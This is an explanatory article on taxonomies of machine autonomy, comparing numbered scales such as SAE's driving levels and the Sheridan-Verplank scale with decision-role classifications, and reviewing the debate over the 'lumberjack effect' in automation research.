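# Taxonomies of autonomy for AI and robotic systems: numbered levels and decision roles

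## What an autonomy taxonomy classifies

An autonomy taxonomy sorts machines by how much they do without people. Engineers and researchers have written taxonomies for cars, drones, surgical robots and AI agents, and the standards body ISO (2025) has published one for earth-moving machinery. Most are either numbered scales or decision-role classifications. A numbered scale places a system on a series of levels, usually from full human control to none. Well-known examples are the ten-point scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 and the driving levels, 0 to 5, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A decision-role classification states what part the human and the machine each play in a given decision. The two kinds give readers different information, but they overlap, since the driving levels are based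 on the roles of driver and machine.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation is a machine's performance of a function that a person would otherwise perform. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, use a toaster to illustrate the usual line between automation and autonomy. A toaster that runs for a fixed time regardless of the bread is automation. One that sensed how brown the toast was and used that to decide when to stop would have some autonomy. Other writers draw the line elsewhere or hardly draw one. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, for example, quotes a definition of automation that includes technology that "makes decisions".

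Autonomy here means the extent to which a system makes and carries out decisions in a task without human involvement. A task is a piece of work with a goal, such as bringing a meal to an address. A function is a job within the task that somebody or something has to perform, such as steering or spotting obstacles. A decision is a choice among options during the task, such as whether to cross now or wait. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an official technical report on medical equipment that divides a decision into generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. A surgeon might keep some of these parts while a robot performs the rest.

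Whether a system counts as autonomous depends on which task is being classified. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) considers a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous in that it replaces the owner's direction about when and where to vacuum, since vacuuming is simply the machine's function. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, count a vacuum that cleans an assigned area without human intervention as fully autonomous in its operation. The two differ because the first considers the task of keeping a home clean, while the second considers the task of cleaning a given floor. The review *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* likewise codes a robot as fully autonomous if it handles every action itself after a person tells it to fetch food. Autonomy is also relative to a particular agent. According to *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*,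 an agent can depend on another agent for one task and be autonomous from it in the next.

A system's capability is what it can do successfully, which is different from what people permit it to do alone. The two are easy to confuse. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of AI agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

Definitions also part ways over how a machine reaches its decisions. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to achieve goals by its own means, without human intervention, while adapting to changes in its environment. A thermostat fails, he argues, because it runs a fixed controller for fixed goals and its inputs need no interpretation. Goodrich and colleagues score a thermostat quite differently. They take every course of events that a machine's algorithm can produce, from any starting state and within a time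 limit, and call this set the behavior potential, BP. The success potential, SP, is the part of the set in which the machine reaches its goal. Their measure is then

fulfillment = |SP| / |BP|

and a machine with a fulfillment of one always succeeds without help. If the goal is to keep a room at or below some temperature, a thermostat with a strong enough air conditioner and enough time gets exactly that score. So the thermostat is autonomous in that it needs no human input, they conclude, but not in the sense of being able to produce many interesting behaviors. Nobody has made a mistake here. Sifakis cares how the machine decides, and Goodrich and colleagues are measuring how often it would need rescuing.

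Many papers about robots use the word "autonomy" without defining it. Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 papers on human-robot interaction that used some form of the word in the title, abstract or keywords. They found that 238 used it only as a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 defined it, though 137 of those did so only by implication. The most common meaning, in 178 papers, was the absence of a human operator while the robot runs. SAE International dropped the term "autonomous" in the 2021 edition of its driving automation taxonomy because some people apply it to every driving level and others only to the top one. In law, autonomy also means self-governance, which no car has, since driving systems run on algorithms and follow their users' commands.

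### A delivery robot called "level 4"

The City of Boston describes sidewalk delivery robots as usually either self-driving or controlled by a remote operator who sees through the robot's cameras. In January 2022, Serve Robotics announced a "Level 4" model. Food On Demand's *Serve Robotics Launches First Level 4 Self Driving Delivery Robots* explained Level 4 as the ability to operate routinely without human intervention. In remarks published by FreightWaves, chief executive Ali Kashani said that in areas with Level 4 switched on, the robot stops sending video to its remote helpers and drives by itself. He said the robot turns video on while crossing intersections and can request assistance when it meets something unexpected.

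A city official who reads "level 4" learns that the robot mostly operates by itself, but not whether the person on the video feed approves each crossing or merely watches, or who picked the route. SAE International excludes the choice of destination and route from the driving task that its levels describe, although a fleet operator may automate those choices too. The robot also might not qualify as Level 4. A Level 4 feature must perform its own fallback, the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, and SAE International classes a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person for this as Level 3. The robot's level therefore depends on what Serve's helpers do. They might take over from a robot in trouble, or they might advise one that has already stopped safely. The levels are for motor vehicles on roads, so a company that applies one to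 a sidewalk robot is using it outside its intended scope.

The other family of taxonomies classifies systems by decision role, meaning who holds each decision right. A decision right is the authority to propose, select, approve, execute or veto an action. A company might well sell the following two invented robots under the same level number.

| Decision | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the customer | Software selects it | A dispatcher selects it |
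| Crossing a road | Software proposes, a remote operator approves | Software selects and executes |
| Stopping the robot | The remote operator can stop it at any time | The remote operator can stop it at any time |

With the table, the official knows whom to call about a bad crossing. The official can also use it to apply some common shorthand. A human is in the loop if the machine needs approval for each action, on the loop if the human can supervise and stop it, and out of the loop if the human has no part while it runs. Robot A's operator is in the loop at every crossing and on the loop between crossings, so no single term describes the operator's role for the whole trip.

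### What the label attaches to

A taxonomy of autonomy levels has to specify what the levels apply to. Journalists often assign a level to the vehicle, as Božović (2026) did in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*. SAE International assigns it to whichever driving feature is engaged at the moment, and recommends against terms that make the vehicle, rather than the driving, the object of automation. One car could have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and be at Level 0 whenever the driver engages none of them, so the car itself has no single level. SAE International has not always used the same unit. In a 2017 presentation, it applied the levels to all the functions a driver can engage simultaneously, and held that nobody needed to define a "feature" at all.

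A taxonomy can also classify a smaller unit, a single decision, as in the robot table, or a larger one, the human and machine together. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) uses the larger unit. It treats the degree of automation as depending on how the operator and the automated components divide control and decision-making, with both contributing to the task at once at intermediate levels.

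Classifying the human and machine as a pair raises another problem, because in many models their involvement adds up to a fixed total, so that 90% human means 10% robot. Kim and colleagues treat the two amounts as independent. They compare a teleoperated robot, which would sit idle without its operator, with a drone swarm, which typically has a heavily involved operator and drones that do a lot on their own. A scale that counts only human involvement gives both the same low autonomy score.

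### What the numbers can mean

On a nominal scale, numbers only name categories. A city could swap the numbers of two bus routes without changing anything except the signs. An ordinal scale also ranks the categories, but the gaps between ranks can vary. The runner in second place may have beaten the runner in third by a second or by ten minutes. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so a rise from 10 to 15 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 25. Averages make sense for temperatures, but they make little sense for finishing places and none for bus routes.

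In 2021, SAE International tried to stop people from treating autonomy levels as points on an interval scale. It declared its level assignments "Nominal, Rather than Ordinal" and forbade fractions such as 2.5. In explaining this, however, SAE denies only that a higher level is better, more sophisticated or later to market. The levels are still ordered by how much of the driving falls to the machine. A Level 3 feature can rely on a person to take over when it fails, a Level 4 feature cannot, and Level 5 removes the limits on where the feature can drive.

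Nothing about numbered levels implies that they are evenly spaced. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) proposes estimating a machine's level from its actions. An observer compares the machine's sequence of actions with a table of human actions, computes how many edits would turn one sequence into the other, and converts the result into a level. For example, a score from 2.0 to 2.9 gives level 2, and a score from 3.0 to 3.9 gives level 3. The proposal is conceptual and the conversion illustrative, but bands of equal width make sense only if the levels are evenly spaced, and the difference between having a human fallback and not having one doesn't correspond to a fixed number of edits.

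Sometimes systems cannot even be ranked by autonomy. Suppose robot A picks its own route but asks permission to cross, while robot B follows a dispatcher's route but crosses without asking. Ranking them requires deciding how much choosing a route counts relative to deciding to cross. Sifakis divides autonomy into perception, building a model of the surroundings, managing goals, planning and self-adaptation. He accepts that his architecture yields only a partial order, in which some pairs of systems cannot be ranked, and this order covers only agents with identical goals.

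### Purposes and tests

Whether any of this is a defect depends on what the taxonomy is for. Designers want help dividing up work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered their taxonomy as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Buyers and researchers want to compare systems. The public wants to know what a product will do and what it expects of them, and legislators need to specify which machines a rule covers. After an accident, people want to know who was responsible. SAE International claims several of these uses at once for its six levels: clarifying the driver's role, settling the scope of laws, framing technical requirements and providing a common shorthand.

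Four tests follow from these purposes, and the rest of the discussion relies on them.

1. Can two raters agree on the category? If not, a law that uses it will apply to whomever the rater pleases.
2. Does the category tell people what to do? Users and operators need this, and so does anyone assigning blame.
3. Does it allow comparison between systems?
4. Does it stay true when conditions change?

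If careful authors can differ over a thermostat, which has only two states, raters without a shared definition will differ over a robot. Even a shared definition may not be enough to produce agreement. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level, which expresses the design intention and typically comes from the manufacturer's own knowledge of the system. An outside rater who has only the car can therefore check very little.

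SAE International itself seems to have worried about the second test. The old short name for Level 3, "Conditional Driving Automation", contains no instruction for the driver. In the September 2026 edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, the short description of Level 3 states that a human has to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. The new wording was meant to make the differences among levels easier to understand, and it does so by naming the human's job. In medicine, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* similarly recommends reporting who sets goals, approves high-risk actions, overrides the system and remains accountable, because a single autonomy label can hide differences in all of these.

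Comparisons between studies go wrong when "autonomy" refers to a different quantity in each. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy increased people's trust in a robot and another in which it reduced it. In their explanation, the first study appears to have measured how rarely humans intervened, and the second how clever the robot seemed. Because these quantities differ, both findings could be right, and averaging them would be useless.

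Changing conditions are the hardest of the four. Goodrich and colleagues mention a clothes dryer that adjusts its heat by sensing moisture until the owner overrides it with a fixed setting, and an autopilot that disengages in bad weather. Serve's robots were at "Level 4" only in areas where the company had enabled it. Pittman warns that a system may turn out more or less autonomous in use than its designers stated. SAE International deals with the problem by tying levels to design intent, so a Level 5 feature does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot handle. By the same rule, a person who falls asleep in the driver's seat while a Level 3 feature drives still has the duty to take over. This helps a court decide who was responsible, but it does not protect other drivers on the road. A list of decision roles can become inaccurate in the same way, for instance if the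 operator with the power to stop Robot B is busy watching six other robots.

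## How numbered scales are built

In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what people do better than machines, such as judging and improvising, and what machines do better than people, such as responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely. Engineers know this as Fitts's list, and can use it to assign each job to whichever side is stronger. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reports a common complaint that this method looks only for places where a machine could replace a person, so every job ends up either manual or automated.

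Numbered scales describe the levels between fully manual and fully automated control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed theirs in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which is about underwater vehicles with cameras and arms that a person operates from a distance. Nobody could yet build a robot to do one-off seabed jobs on its own, but computers had become small and cheap enough to help with parts of them. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed the levels to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. They did not intend the levels as guidance for designers.

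### Ten levels for one decision

At about the same time, Sheridan's laboratory at MIT was working on a manipulator arm that could take a nut off a bolt. The arm would grip the nut, give it half a turn and pull. If the nut resisted strongly, it was still on the thread, so the arm would turn it again. Suppose the nut has rusted in place, and a person or the machine has to choose whether to turn harder, cut the bolt or leave it alone. The 1978 levels divide that choice as follows.

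1. The human decides what to do and hands the job to the computer, which only carries it out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options. The human still picks one.
3. The computer also suggests one of the options, which the human is free to ignore.
4. The computer selects the action, and the human decides whether it happens. The human has gone from choosing among several options to accepting or refusing one.
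5. The computer carries out its own selection as soon as the human approves.
6. The computer tells the human what it is about to do, early enough for the human to stop it, and then goes ahead. Silence meant no at level 5, and now it means yes.
7. The computer does the whole job without waiting for anyone, and must report afterwards what it did.
8. The computer reports only if the human asks.
9. The computer reports only if it decides that the human should know.
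10. The computer also decides whether to do the job in the first place.

These steps are of several kinds. Up to level 4, the computer takes over more and more of the choosing. Levels 5 and 6 are about what it takes for the action to start, and human factors researchers call them management by consent and management by exception, respectively. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what people find out about the action, since the arm does the same thing to the nut at each level. That difference would matter a great deal to an accident investigator, but not to an engineer who wanted to know how much work the arm does. Cummings considers the scale to be mainly about who has authority over the final decision, and much less about how human and computer work together. Most of the steps can be rewritten as statements about who holds which decision right.

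The levels also leave out quantities that matter in practice, such as time limits. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a 2023 review, describes level 6 for a farm robot as giving the human a limited time to veto the robot's decision. The robot is at level 6 whether that limit is two seconds or two hours. With a two-second limit, an operator who glances at another screen loses the chance to veto, so the robot is effectively at level 7 for that operator.

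### Several lists under one name

People who cite the Sheridan-Verplank scale often mean a list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which also has ten levels but defines some of them differently. Shorter versions also circulate, such as the eight-level "revised" scale in PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, written for the oil and gas industry. All three lists agree closely on levels 5, 6 and 7 but differ on most of the others.

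| Level | 1978 report | 2000 list | PetroWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human decides, computer carries out | Computer gives no help | Human does everything except the physical operation |
| 2 | Computer works out the options | Computer offers a complete set of options | Human asks for options and picks one |
| 3 | Computer suggests one option | Computer narrows the options to a few | Computer suggests options |
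| 4 | Computer selects, human decides whether it happens | Computer suggests one option | Computer suggests options and proposes one |
| 8 | Computer acts and reports if asked | Computer acts and reports if asked | Computer does everything autonomously |
| 9 | Computer acts and reports if it sees fit | Computer acts and reports if it sees fit | No such level |
| 10 | Computer also decides whether to do the job | Computer decides everything and ignores the human | No such level |

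In PetroWiki's version, level 8 describes a machine at the very top of the scale. On the other two lists, a level 8 machine must still report what it did if asked. The bottom of the scale has also changed. Designing Buildings, a construction industry website, keeps the older wording, in which the computer carries out the task even at level 1. That wording suited a seabed arm that nobody could move by hand. The 2000 list starts lower, with a human who gets no help from a computer.

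Two careful raters can agree on every fact about a machine and still assign it different numbers because they are using different lists. This disagreement is easy to fix, since anyone who reports a level can also name the list it comes from.

### Four stages, each with its own level

All ten levels concern a choice, but a person or machine has to gather and interpret information before there are options to choose from. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore started from a simplified model of how people process information, in which a person senses something, interprets it using working memory, decides and responds. They turned each step into a function that a machine could perform.

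- *Information acquisition* is sensing and registering data. A radar that tracks aircraft does this, and so does software that highlights or filters what an operator sees.
- *Information analysis* is drawing inferences from the data, for example by predicting where an aircraft will be in five minutes.
- *Decision selection* is choosing among alternatives, such as which of two aircraft should turn.
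- *Action implementation* is carrying out the choice. Parasuraman and colleagues mention photocopiers, which can leave sorting and stapling to the user or do some or all of it themselves.

Each stage gets its own level. A system then has a profile of four numbers in place of a single one.

It is less clear whether the same ten levels fit all four stages. Cummings describes the 2000 paper as applying them to perception and cognition as well as to action, while the farm-robot review uses them only for the decision and action stages. The wording of the levels fits the narrower use better. "Suggests one alternative" makes sense for a choice, but it is hard to say what a camera would be doing at that level. For the two information stages, the numbers therefore show little more than which system automates more, unless whoever assigns them also describes each level.

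The landing of a US Airways jet on the Hudson River in 2009 shows that the stages of a single task can have different levels of automation. The captain ran through the outcomes in his head and chose to ditch in the river rather than try to reach a nearby airport. Cummings notes that when an Airbus A320 loses all its engines, its flight control system trims the plane, computes the best gliding speed and adjusts the pitch, which pilots find hard to maintain. The decision about where to land was therefore at the bottom of the scale, while much of the analysis and action needed for a good glide was near the top. A single level for the whole landing would be wrong for at least one of these, and an average would be wrong for both.

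Advice about what to automate also needs this separation, because a single level for the whole system can't express different recommendations for different functions. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a National Academies panel report, recommended reliable, high-level automation for acquiring, integrating and presenting information. For choosing decisions and actions, it recommended high levels only in tasks with relatively little uncertainty and risk. A computer might then track every aircraft and predict conflicts, but leave the more uncertain or risky decisions to the controller.

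Even a profile describes a system only at a particular moment. Designers can let the level of any stage vary with the demands of the work, according to PetroWiki, which follows the 2000 paper. Researchers on undersea arms had already distinguished between *sharing* control, when human and computer work on the same task at the same time, and *trading* it, when one hands the task to the other. The operator of the nut-removing arm could take control back by pulling on the control stick. An arm that alternates between hand control and a stored program has two profiles, and their average doesn't describe it at any point during the job.

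Some reviews of robots divide the work differently. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* examines which sensing and actuation capabilities researchers typically automate, so a robot can count as automated in moving but manual in interpreting a person's face. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* proposes that hospitals report who holds authority, what a robot can sense, plan or execute, what its software can recommend or explain, and how far the clinical workflow can proceed without continuous input. This list is broader than the four stages and mixes capability with permission.

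### Levels made from combinations of functions

A scale can also divide the work into functions and still end up with a single number. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, did this for people who control a changing process through a computer, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Each level is a different way of allocating four functions between the operator and the computer: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. They wanted levels between manual and automatic that would keep the operator involved, and they tested them in experiments with a simulated task.

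| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
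| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Batch processing resembles the modes in an MD-11 airliner in which the pilot picks a speed, heading or altitude and the autopilot flies it. In a rigid system, which is more unusual, the computer draws up a short list of options and the human must pick one without adding others.

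In three of the nine steps up the table, the human regains some of the work, which the level numbers don't show. From level 3 to level 4, the human regains a share of the implementing. From level 6 to level 7, the human again becomes the only one who selects, while the computer takes over all of the generating. From level 7 to level 8, the human can propose options again but can no longer select among them. Ranking rigid system (level 7) above blended decision making (level 6) assumes that the computer's sole control over generating options counts for more than a share in selecting among them. That may be sensible, but an operator who thinks that the person who selects is in charge would reverse the two levels, and the table doesn't establish which order is right.

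Beer, Fisk and Rogers adapted this approach to robots in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014). They define a robot's autonomy as the extent to which it can sense its environment, plan and act toward a goal without external control, and they use these three functions in their scale. Suppose a household robot has to bring someone a glass of water. The first of their ten levels is *manual*, where the human does the whole job. In *teleoperation* the human steers the robot and may have it help with part of the action, such as gripping the glass. In *assisted teleoperation* the robot steers away by itself if the human is about to drive it into a table. In *batch processing* the human makes the plan and the robot carries it out. In *decision support* both propose plans, but the human chooses.

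From the sixth level on, the robot can do the whole errand, and the levels differ in how the human is involved. In *shared control with human initiative*, the human watches and steps in if the robot has difficulty. In *shared control with robot initiative*, the robot asks for help. Under *executive control*, the human gives a general goal, such as going to the kitchen, and the robot works out the rest. Under *supervisory control*, the robot does everything while the human monitors it continuously and can override it. Under *full autonomy*, the robot performs all three functions without human intervention.

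Beer, Fisk and Rogers rank supervisory control above executive control, but this order is debatable for the same reason as the order in Endsley and Kaber's table. Under executive control, a person can send the robot to the kitchen and go and read a book, while a supervisor has to keep watching the robot. If autonomy means that nobody has to attend to the machine, executive control should rank higher. Ranking supervisory control higher makes sense if setting the goal counts for more than watching.

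Each of these scales has ten levels, but the same number can mean different things on different scales. Endsley and Kaber put shared control at level 4, while Beer, Fisk and Rogers put one kind at level 6 and another at level 7. At level 5 on the Sheridan-Verplank scale, the computer selects an action and the human approves it, whereas the human does the selecting at level 5 on both newer scales. Three of Sheridan and Verplank's levels are based on reports to the human, but the newer scales do not use such reports to order their levels, so a machine that explains everything it did could have the same level as one that explains nothing.

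### Averaging a profile

Since a profile of four numbers is awkward to put in a headline, people may be tempted to average it. Two invented systems are enough to show what goes wrong. System A gathers and analyzes information almost entirely by itself, then leaves the choice and the action mostly to a person. System B depends on a person to collect and interpret the information, but then chooses and acts largely alone. Their levels for acquisition, analysis, decision and action are

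A = (8, 8, 2, 1)

B = (2, 2, 7, 8)

One profile dominates another if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. Neither of these profiles dominates the other, because A is higher at the first two stages and B at the last two. Both add up to 19, so both average 4.75 and are equally automated by that measure.

Since the levels are ordinal, anyone may renumber them as long as they stay in the same order. One committee could change level 8 to level 10 and move the old levels 9 and 10 to 11 and 12. Another could leave level 8 alone, change level 2 to level 5, and give the old levels 3 to 6 new values between 5 and 7. Both schemes preserve the order, and the machines being rated stay the same.

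| Labels | Average of A | Average of B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.75 | 4.75 | Tie |
| Level 8 becomes 10 | 5.75 | 5.25 | A |
| Level 2 becomes 5 | 5.5 | 6.25 | B |

If machines A and B can tie, or either can win, depending on how a committee numbers the levels, the result reflects the numbering rather than the machines. Evenly spaced levels would rule out such renumbering, but nobody has shown that the step from "approve" to "veto" is as large as the step from "reports if asked" to "reports if it sees fit". Weighting some stages more heavily does not help either, because the weights would multiply the same arbitrary numbers.

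Some ways of summarizing the profiles give the same ranking under any relabeling that preserves the order of the levels. Comparing the lowest level in each profile ranks B higher, 2 to 1. Comparing the second-highest level ranks A higher, 8 to 7. These results contradict each other, so someone still has to choose which rule to use. Both rules also assume that level 8 in acquiring information ranks equal to level 8 in carrying out an action, which is doubtful because the ten levels were worded for decisions.

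Averaging the levels also loses information. Four stages with ten levels each allow 10,000 profiles but only 37 averages, and 592 of the profiles share the average of 4.75. Someone who learns only the average can't tell whether the operator has to watch for a misleading display, as with system A, or for an action nobody asked for, as with system B. The operators of the two systems would need different training.

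Researchers have nevertheless kept looking for a single score, and Pittman surveys several attempts. One, by Hrabia and colleagues in 2015, scores a system separately on six dimensions, including adaptation, learning and decision making, and combines the results into one continuous value. Pittman considers this score highly precise. However, the six scales lack equal units, and combining them into a decimal does not create any, so the score can be no more meaningful than the scales and the rule for combining them. Another attempt, by Meakin in 2021, takes the number of changes in the machine's environment, subtracts the number of times a supervisor interacted with the machine, and divides the result by the number of changes. Counts have equal units, so averaging over several missions makes sense. But the measure covers only how often people stepped in, and treats a one-word approval the same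 as a rescue.

### Where a single number works

Numbered scales are still useful for communication. A level fits into a headline or a conversation, and a reader can learn the ten steps in a few minutes. A four-stage profile takes longer to explain, and most readers would have to look up which number belongs to which stage. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticized numbered scales as a way to design systems, but Sheridan and Verplank never intended them for that purpose.

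The scales have also given people in distant fields a shared vocabulary. Cummings, who spent more than a decade trying to get engineers to consider the human early in a design, calls the levels imperfect but says they have helped engineers picture the range of possible designs and argue about competing ones. Before the scales existed, engineers had no short way to specify a design between manual and automatic. The vocabulary has spread from undersea vehicles to farm robots and oil wells. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, also contains a table of levels.

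Levels can also rank systems correctly when only one decision is in question, such as when to cross a road. In the invented example, delivery robot A needs an operator's approval to cross, so its crossings are at level 5. Robot B's crossings are at level 6 if its operator is warned in time to stop them, and at level 7 if the operator is told only afterwards. Either way, robot B has more autonomy in crossing roads, and it still ranks higher if the levels are relabeled in the same order. This ranking is enough for a city that worries mainly about collisions at crossings.

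## Whether levels help designers and operators

The stages and levels of automation proposed by Parasuraman and colleagues can help designers decide what to automate only if a system's level predicts something about its operators, such as how hard they have to work or whether they can take over when the system fails.

### The lumberjack effect

The best-known prediction of this kind, the lumberjack effect, is that more automation helps people in routine work but hurts them more when it fails. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, compares automation to a tree that stands while it is correct and falls when it fails. One supposed reason failures do more harm under more automation is that operators lose situation awareness, meaning they no longer know the system's state or where it is heading. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test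 of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a computer aid that helps surgeons find their way inside a patient. With a highly automated aid, surgeons should be faster and more accurate while the aid works, but perform worse if it makes a mistake.

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea in 2014 with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier experiments. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. All else being equal, one system has a higher degree of automation than another if it has a higher level at some stage or automates a later stage. This rule cannot rank systems A and B from the averaging example. None of the 18 experiments compared such a pair, so the meta-analysis can't help a designer choose between A and B.

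The team ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by result. They counted results as tied unless they differed by a statistically significant amount. They then computed Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if they are opposite. For instance, tau is 0.82 if people did better with the highest of three degrees of automation than with the other two, which tied. The team then averaged the taus.

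| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | 0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit to routine performance looks solid, but the harm when automation fails is less certain. All the tests were one-tailed, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, only the result for routine performance would be significant at the usual 5% level. The workload result is weaker than it looks, because the t statistic in the same published table, −1.28 for 12 experiments, corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about 0.11. The ranking also ignores effect sizes, so a half-second delay and a crash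 can each count as one change of rank. An experiment too small to detect a difference counts as showing none.

Onnasch and her colleagues found the sharpest contrast between automation that only analyzes information and automation that also helps select the action. In the six experiments that included both kinds, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. Judging from the published table, the second figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, both run by members of the same team. Onnasch's group reasoned that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. It therefore advised designers to leave operators some part in selecting and carrying out actions wherever a bad takeover would have serious consequences. The group also doubted the common advice that medium levels are best, because each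 step up seemed to bring both more benefit and more risk.

If they are right, asking whether the operator still chooses what to do in each task is more useful to a designer than placing the task on a ten-level scale.

### Nuclear crews and a stuck valve

Most of the people in these experiments were students. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that one of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Of the four, only the one with airline pilots showed a benefit in routine work. Air traffic controllers showed no significant effect on any measure, and the military personnel did worse in routine work with more automation.

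This is also thin evidence against the effect. One of the military experiments had six participants and the other had three per condition, so they may have found no difference only because they were too small to detect one. The pooled results included the pilot experiment only for routine performance, although the 2014 team also cited it as an example of the full trade-off.

After years of simulator studies of automation in nuclear control rooms, Jamieson and Skraaning gave a talk about losing faith in levels, titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020, published online in 2019), they tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. Eight crews each used a computerized system to run test procedures under four conditions,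 one manual and three that automated the procedure to increasing degrees.

In every scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a block valve to stop the flow. A disturbance followed, such as a leak or an electrical failure, and then the reactor shut down automatically. Both events made the stuck valve important again, because an open valve could let coolant escape and the temperature fall too fast.

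Neither response time nor task performance differed significantly among the four conditions. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, which accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores. This is the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues gave five arguments that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. The most important is that a valve stuck but the procedure system kept working, and a working system might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. To test the effect, the experimenters would have had to switch the system off or make it give bad advice.

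Wickens and colleagues also objected to how the experiment measured situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. The operators also reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect.

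Jamieson and Skraaning held to their skeptical conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To address criticism of their sample size, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, and the differences in response time and performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). They also noted that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself included indirect measures of situation awareness, such as counting an operator's errors as signs of lost awareness. They suggested that the operators' complaints might reflect unfamiliarity with a new system.

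The extra data weaken the objection about sample size, but data about stuck valves can't show what happens when the procedure system fails. The experiment therefore does not refute the lumberjack effect for the students and simple tasks in which researchers found it. That is not enough reason for control room designers to rely on the effect, because predicting how a nuclear crew will perform from a level of automation requires evidence from such crews, and so far there is very little.

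### What counts as a failure

The argument over the valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to propose a taxonomy of automation failures, which a journal published in 2024 with 15 commentaries. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues summarize its main categories in *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024). In an elementary failure, a single component breaks. In a systemic failure, equipment, logic or functions that work separately fail in combination. A third category covers breakdowns between people and automation, and a separate one covers human and organizational slips.

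Van Paassen and colleagues instead sort failures by mechanism. They discuss two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in which a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. MCAS was meant to correct the plane's handling near a stall. The original version acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. It then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this for as long as the conditions held. In both crashes, the sensor reading was false. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that a person watching that reading would have seen the plane accelerate and climb normally, and concluded that the sensor had failed.

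Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only if the plane's two sensors agree, and only once per event. The redesigned system is much less dangerous, but its level is the same because it still acts without the pilot's approval. A pilot who knew only the level would not know what a faulty sensor could cause.

Mica Endsley, who had built one of the ten-level scales with David Kaber, defended the lumberjack effect in the 2024 exchange. She agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning that a stuck valve was a realistic failure, but shared most of the other objections to their experiment. In her view, the effect is probabilistic, so a few experiments that fail to find it do not refute it. She also pointed to a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and judged that in 58% of them pilots had lost situation awareness or fallen out of the loop. These cases show that the problem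 occurs among professionals outside the laboratory, but not that it becomes more common with more automation, because the list leaves out all the flights on which nothing went wrong.

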